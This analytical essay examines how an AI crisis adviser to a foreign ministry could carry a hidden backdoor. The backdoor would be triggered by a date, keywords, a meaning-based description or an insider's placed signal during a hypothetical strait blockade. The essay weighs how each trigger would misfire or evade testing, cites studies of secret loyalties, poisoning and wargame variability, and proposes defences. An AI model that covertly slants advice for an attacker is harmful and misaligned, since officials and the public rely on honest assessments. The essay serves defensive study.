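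As the trigger, the attacker could use a calendar date, the names and topics involved, a description that the model matches by meaning, or a signal that a person places in documents once the blockade begins. The table shows when each rule's condition would be met. The date rule covers any stated date from 1 November onward, and the names rule needs both "Oresk" and "blockade".

| What the adviser receives | Date | Names and topics | Meaning | Placed signal |
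|---|---|---|---|---|
| April: a history of the 1987 Oresk blockade | Off | On | Off, if the model notices the tense | Off |
| June: an exercise cable, dated 20 November, about an Oresk blockade | On | On | Depends on whether the model believes it | Off |
| 1 November: a note on fishing quotas | On | Off | Off | Off |
| 12 November: Velmark begins "safety inspections" of every ship in the Oresk Strait | On | Off | Depends on the model's judgement | Off |
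| 13 November: newspapers call it a blockade | On | On | On | Off |
| 14 November: a shipping insurance notice containing the signal | On | Off | Off | On |

### A calendar date

A date is a suitable trigger for an attacker who is planning the blockade or knows the plan. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models that respond to a stated year, but their work doesn't show that anyone can choose the right date ten months ahead.

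Military plans get delayed. If Velmark intended to move on 1 November but was delayed until 12 November, an adviser handling 500 queries a day would answer about 5,500 while the rule was active but before the crisis had begun. An attacker with no inside knowledge would do much worse. If the blockade were equally likely to begin in any of the next 24 months, a rule limited to one month would have a 1 in 24 chance of covering its start.

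Exercises can trigger a date rule early because planners often set the scenarios in the future. A wargame run in June that uses November dates would meet the condition five months too soon. The rule could also miss the real event if staff paste in undated extracts and nothing else supplies the date.

This is also the easiest cue to test for. The ministry can put later dates in the system prompt, as long as it follows up any suspicious result by repeating the test with new questions and on a clean model.

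### Names and topics

A brief from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes a hypothetical model that becomes "incredibly dovish", or unreliable, at the mention of a particular city. According to the brief, one mention in a military system could bias the answer to every later question.

Zhang and Pei have shown that models can respond to combinations of ordinary words. But a foreign ministry that depends on the Oresk Strait will discuss the strait and blockades all year in history papers, contingency plans and exercises. If 2% of the adviser's 500 daily queries mention both, the rule will activate about 2,500 times between the start of March and 12 November.

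The rule could then fail to activate on the day, because Velmark calls its action a safety inspection. Requiring more words would reduce early activations but make such missed activations more likely. Zhang and Pei measured activation only on questions that contained all the required words, so their rates don't show how often a real report would leave one out.

A tester who hasn't predicted the blockade still has a good chance of finding such a rule by asking the same question about the Oresk Strait and another strait, then comparing the answers. The rule is a standing bias about a topic, and it is connected to the crisis only because people discuss the topic more once the crisis starts.

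### A description matched by meaning

A rule based on meaning comes closest to a true crisis trigger, and there is good evidence that models can follow a new crisis from documents. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on the war that broke out in the Middle East in late February 2026, after their training cutoffs. At each of 11 turning points between 27 February and 6 March, the models received only news published by then and answered questions about what might follow. They often reasoned well about military costs and deterrence, and were more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous political signals among several states.

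A crisis rule would have to work while the signals are still ambiguous. If a navy stops every ship for "safety", for example, officials themselves might disagree for a day or two about whether a blockade has begun. Li and colleagues also found that some models anticipated escalation before the fighting started, so a rule that relied on the model's own assessment might activate during the tense weeks beforehand. The study did not test triggers or ask the models to identify when a crisis began.

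A hidden rule can also depend on meaning, as the reworded triggers in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* showed. Lamerton and Roger planted a stronger and more elaborate rule that favoured one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act on them.

| Conversations tested | Models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters |
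|---|---|
| Condition present, chosen politician | Active in 69.5–70% |
| Condition absent, chosen politician | Active in 1.5–2.5% |
| Condition present, a different politician | Active in 0–1% |

These false trigger rates are more informative than rates measured on general questions, because the test conversations resembled the real condition. They would still be a problem for the attacker. If the ministry shows the adviser 20 near misses a week, such as exercises and old cables, a rate of 1.5 to 2.5% would produce 11 to 18 false activations before 12 November. After that date, about three in ten crisis questions would get normal advice, which might make the adviser look inconsistent. The larger models did no better than the smallest, so these results don't suggest that scale alone would solve the attacker's problem.

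The rule was also less reliable in conversations unlike those used in training. When Lamerton and Roger tested each model with an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition, the behaviour appeared in 8 to 10 of 20 conversations. These counts may overstate the rule's effect, since the smallest model gave similar answers in 14 of 20 conversations before it was trained to be disloyal. A blockade that began ten months after training would probably differ even more from the attacker's examples.

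When testers did not know which politician benefited, five standard techniques found nothing, even when the testers knew the condition. With 30 attempts for each technique and model, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 10%. When testers knew the politician, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 7 to 17% of attempts on the main models. Most of these techniques tried to make the model reveal its loyalty. The ministry could instead present invented cables about a blockade and count how often the model recommends waiting. It should also vary who would gain from the delay, since a rule that favours Velmark might not activate when another state closes the strait.

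It is unclear how far an attacker could leave the timing to the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues, concerns models that secretly advance one actor's interests. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the paper places these models on two scales, how narrow the trigger is and how much freedom the model has in choosing its actions. A stated date is at the narrow end of the first scale, and a description of a blockade is broader because the model has to judge the context. The agenda says early work has shown that narrow versions are feasible, but whether anyone can build models that assess their own activation conditions is an open question.

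### A signal placed by a person

The attacker can have a person, rather than the model, recognise that the crisis has started. That person watches the news and, after deciding that the blockade has begun, places a prearranged signal in a document that will reach the adviser, so the model only has to recognise the signal.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a similar possibility for coding models. In its scenario, a foreign intelligence service poisons a model in advance, and the service's insiders at companies and agencies later put a passphrase into selected files. The insiders choose where the hidden behaviour appears, and could also choose when.

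This approach has the strongest experimental support, because backdoor experiments have tested fixed phrases more than any other kind of trigger. It also avoids the most obvious early activations, because histories, exercises and wargames about the Oresk Strait would not contain the signal. If the blockade were postponed, the model would not need to be changed. The backdoor could still misfire. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-phrase backdoor activated on about 1% of other inputs even late in training, which would mean about five misfires a day at 500 queries a day.

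The signal would fail if the document never reached the adviser, or if someone retyped or summarised it first. A closed government network makes delivery harder, but officials bring in outside material during a crisis, including press statements and shipping notices. The attacker also loses some of the advantage of a trigger that needs no delivery, since an insider can be caught and a document can be traced.

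Ordinary tests would almost never contain the signal, even if they simulated a crisis realistically. But a fixed string is the kind of trigger that the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues finds best. Matsuoka adds that an attacker can't count on keeping a trigger secret. If it leaks, defenders can search for it, and other attackers can use it against every organisation that has the same model.

A person can tie hidden behaviour to the start of a crisis by placing a signal when the crisis begins. The backdoor then needs no crisis trigger in the strict sense, because the person judges whether the crisis has begun, much as the operators of Volt Typhoon would.

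### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have put a crisis trigger in an adviser model. The study by Lamerton and Roger comes closest, but its trigger was a user's political views, and the triggered model openly encouraged extreme acts. Slanted advice about a blockade would have to be much more subtle. Li and colleagues tested whether models with no known hidden rule could recognise a real crisis.

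By Matsuoka's rule, these two results make the parts of a meaning-based trigger credible, but they don't show how often the combination would activate. A direct test would need a model with a planted backdoor, news of a real crisis from after its training, and near misses such as exercises and denials. It would also need officials who used the model's advice without knowing about the backdoor, because the attack achieves nothing unless they follow that advice.

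### Whether officials would notice

To recognise that a model's advice has changed, officials need to know how much a clean model's advice normally varies. Wargame studies have measured some of this variation, but they mostly record which action a model chooses, not the longer assessments a ministry would read.

The 2024 studies used models that are now obsolete, but they established that the advice varied. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how three OpenAI models and 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did, with the number of matching actions ranging from 9 for GPT-4o to 16 for GPT-3.5.

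In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a similar Taiwan Strait scenario and collected free-form answers. The same model often recommended substantially different actions when given the same prompt again. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could change the advice more than sampling randomness did.

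Later papers report conflicting results on how readily models escalate. In an early wargame summarised in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), models chose from 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis, and none de-escalated over that period. But in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions across three English-language scenarios. The set-up evidently matters a great deal, so a ministry can't use a published wargame to determine how cautious its own adviser would normally be.

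The largest of these studies is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and the company Scale AI. It expanded 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing details such as which country the model was advising. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force.

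| What the researchers measured in the crisis scenarios | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts on which all five answers agreed | 43% on average, from 25% (DeepSeek) to 72% (Gemini) |
| Prompts whose five answers mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options | 24% on average |
| Share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use, by model | 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) |
| The same share, by country advised | 10% (United States) to 31% (North Korea) |
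| Pairs of models whose choices differed significantly | 27 of 28 |

None of this variation comes from a known backdoor. An official who was advised to threaten force on Monday and to avoid escalation on Tuesday would have no good reason to suspect sabotage. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate some differences or hide others. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the crisis prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

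Ordinary features of a crisis can also change the advice sharply. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between models, using an escalation scale on which tactical nuclear use began at 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. GPT-5.2's median peak per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's was about 850 in both cases. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of GPT-5.2's increase.

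Language can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models received the same fixed history of a crisis and made one final decision, with only the language changed. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A ministry that receives foreign-language cables at the start of a blockade might see its model's advice change because of the language alone.

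Suppose a clean adviser would recommend waiting in 40% of its answers about the Oresk blockade, and a hidden rule raises this to 80%. If the ministry initially puts the chance of such a rule at 2%, one recommendation to wait raises its estimate only to about 4%. If staff ask ten times and the adviser recommends waiting eight times, the estimate rises to about 37%:

$$
\frac{0.02 \times 0.8^8 \times 0.2^2}{0.02 \times 0.8^8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.98 \times 0.4^8 \times 0.6^2} \approx 0.37
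$$

Repeating the question helps, but the calculation assumes that the ministry knows the 40% figure. The ministry has no earlier answers about this blockade, and answers about other crises may be a poor guide. Advice to make a concession or use nuclear weapons would be easier to notice than an ordinary recommendation to wait another day. In Payne's games no model ever made a concession, and every model in the nuclear benchmark chose actual nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its crisis answers.

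The adviser may also influence a decision without recommending anything. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) points out that a model used for analysis selects, ranks and summarises reports before an analyst sees them. It compares this with Israel's failure to foresee the attack of October 1973. Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, but assumed that Egypt would not attack without air superiority, so the reports seemed less important than they were. If the adviser put reports of the Oresk inspections on page six, officials could reach the attacker's conclusion by themselves. The wargame studies did not measure this kind of influence.

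### How serious the threat is

IFP wants the US government to treat hidden triggers as a national security problem. It proposes a $250 million pilot under a new AI Security Office, in which one group would try to plant backdoors and another would try to stop them. IFP also says there are no known strategies for detecting or preventing such attacks. That claim is now too strong for triggers that are fixed strings, because later scanners can detect some of them, but it is closer to the truth for triggers tied to events.

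Banerjee and Aarne consider broad political bias fairly easy to find and basic backdoors already feasible. They think current models lack the awareness and agency for the most serious case, in which a model schemes for its attacker in many situations without needing a trigger. The possible harms they list include skewed policy briefings and intelligence assessments that underestimate an adversary. A crisis trigger based on meaning falls between their basic backdoors and their scheming models, because the model must judge events well but doesn't need a long-term plan.

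They also explain why a state might hesitate. An outsider who poisons public training data cannot know whether the poison will survive filtering or have the intended effect, and a state that gets caught risks retaliation. Both problems matter more for a crisis trigger, because the attacker would be relying on an untested rule when failure or exposure could do it the most harm.

Banerjee and Aarne's report cites one attack outside the laboratory. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later made it possible to bypass DeepSeek-R1's safety rules. Matsuoka found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model's weights. Even if their account of the DeepSeek case is accurate, the method depended on users supplying the right text, so it is stronger evidence for a trigger that uses a deliberately placed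 signal than for one that recognises a crisis.

A model could also have a loyalty that needs no trigger. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists a model that pursues a hidden goal all the time among its most worrying cases. Such a model could favour Velmark whenever the opportunity arose, so it would need no special rule for the Oresk Strait. However, testers would also have chances to notice the loyalty in its answers to peacetime questions. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model can defer to a particular person in ordinary use, but it does not show that anyone planted the behaviour.

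The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency would have AI co-workers in its analytic systems within a couple of years, helping to draft key judgements. Graves, who does not see intent as the main issue, argues that a system with that much access and influence needs the kind of scrutiny that agencies give to trusted employees. A counterintelligence officer would ask whether it behaves differently in high-stakes work than in routine work, and would repeat the vetting as the threat changed. That comparison is well suited to detecting a crisis trigger and would also catch harmful changes that nobody planned, but an officer who checked only in quiet months would have no answers from high-stakes work to compare.

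The strongest reason for doubt is that attackers have simpler options. Matsuoka notes that most observed malicious actions by AI agents required no poisoned weights or stored rules. In July 2025, for example, an attacker used a misconfigured access token to insert destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant. Only a syntax error stopped them from running. In a study he cites, researchers examined 98,380 publicly available add-ons for AI agents and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

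The ministry's attacker has similar choices. A supplier that hosts the adviser could change its instructions on 12 November, and an intruder could alter the cables or add a hidden instruction to one of them. With each method, a person chooses when to act and can try again. A learned crisis rule is therefore mainly a threat to closed networks. This threat is narrower than the policy briefs sometimes suggest, but closed networks may hold a government's most sensitive work.

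### Protection without finding the trigger

Matsuoka recommends designing systems so that their safety doesn't depend on trusting the model. For a model used as an adviser, three measures would reduce the damage from slanted advice even if every test failed to detect a trigger.

The first is to give the same material to a model from a different developer. Simple disagreement between the two means little, since 27 of the 28 pairs that Jensen and colleagues compared differed in crisis scenarios anyway. The ministry should instead record the usual gap and look for a change in it. If *a* is the share of answers in which the adviser recommends waiting and *b* is the share for the other model, the change is

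$$
D = (a_{\text{crisis}} - b_{\text{crisis}}) - (a_{\text{before}} - b_{\text{before}})
$$

Suppose the adviser recommends waiting in 40% of its answers before the blockade and 85% afterwards, while the other model goes from 30% to 35%. The gap grows from 10 points to 50, so *D* is 40 points. The calculation removes any effect the crisis has equally on both models. It can't remove innocent differences in how they react, such as the different responses to deadlines in Payne's games, so a large *D* is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

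The earlier measurements should come from realistic crisis exercises with deadlines. Jensen and colleagues found that two models could behave alike in crises but differently on arms control, so answers to routine policy questions would give the wrong baseline. If an exercise activated the hidden rule, the gap would be unusually large during the exercise, and staff would have time to find out why.

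The models also need separate origins, because two products built on the same downloaded model could carry the same rule, and one set of poisoned web pages could end up in two developers' training data. Software that monitors the adviser could also be backdoored. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier.

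The second measure is to withhold authority from the adviser. It should not be able to send instructions to embassies, lower an alert level or decide by itself which cables a minister sees. Formal limits are not enough, though. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues point out that models may still shape the assessments and options those humans receive.

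The ministry therefore needs people to read some of the original material. Each day of the blockade, staff could pick 30 important cables without consulting the adviser and compare them with its summary. If the adviser omits or plays down one important cable in ten, this check has about a 96% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). The readers should write down their own assessment before they see the adviser's, because its summary may influence what they consider important.

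Finally, the ministry should be able to work without the adviser. A written plan is of little use if nobody has summarised 200 cables by hand for two years. One day a month, a team could handle real cables or an exercise with the adviser switched off, using current contact lists and a fixed rule for who reads what. This would take staff time, but it would also prepare the ministry for a network failure or a supplier that withdraws its service. Officials could then realistically switch off an adviser they found suspicious on 12 November, without having to prove sabotage first.

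Switching off the adviser would not correct advice that officials had already used. Graves argues that an agency in this position has to work out which assessments the model shaped and which decisions relied on them. The ministry can do that only if it has kept the adviser's inputs and answers, with the date and model version, somewhere the adviser cannot change them.
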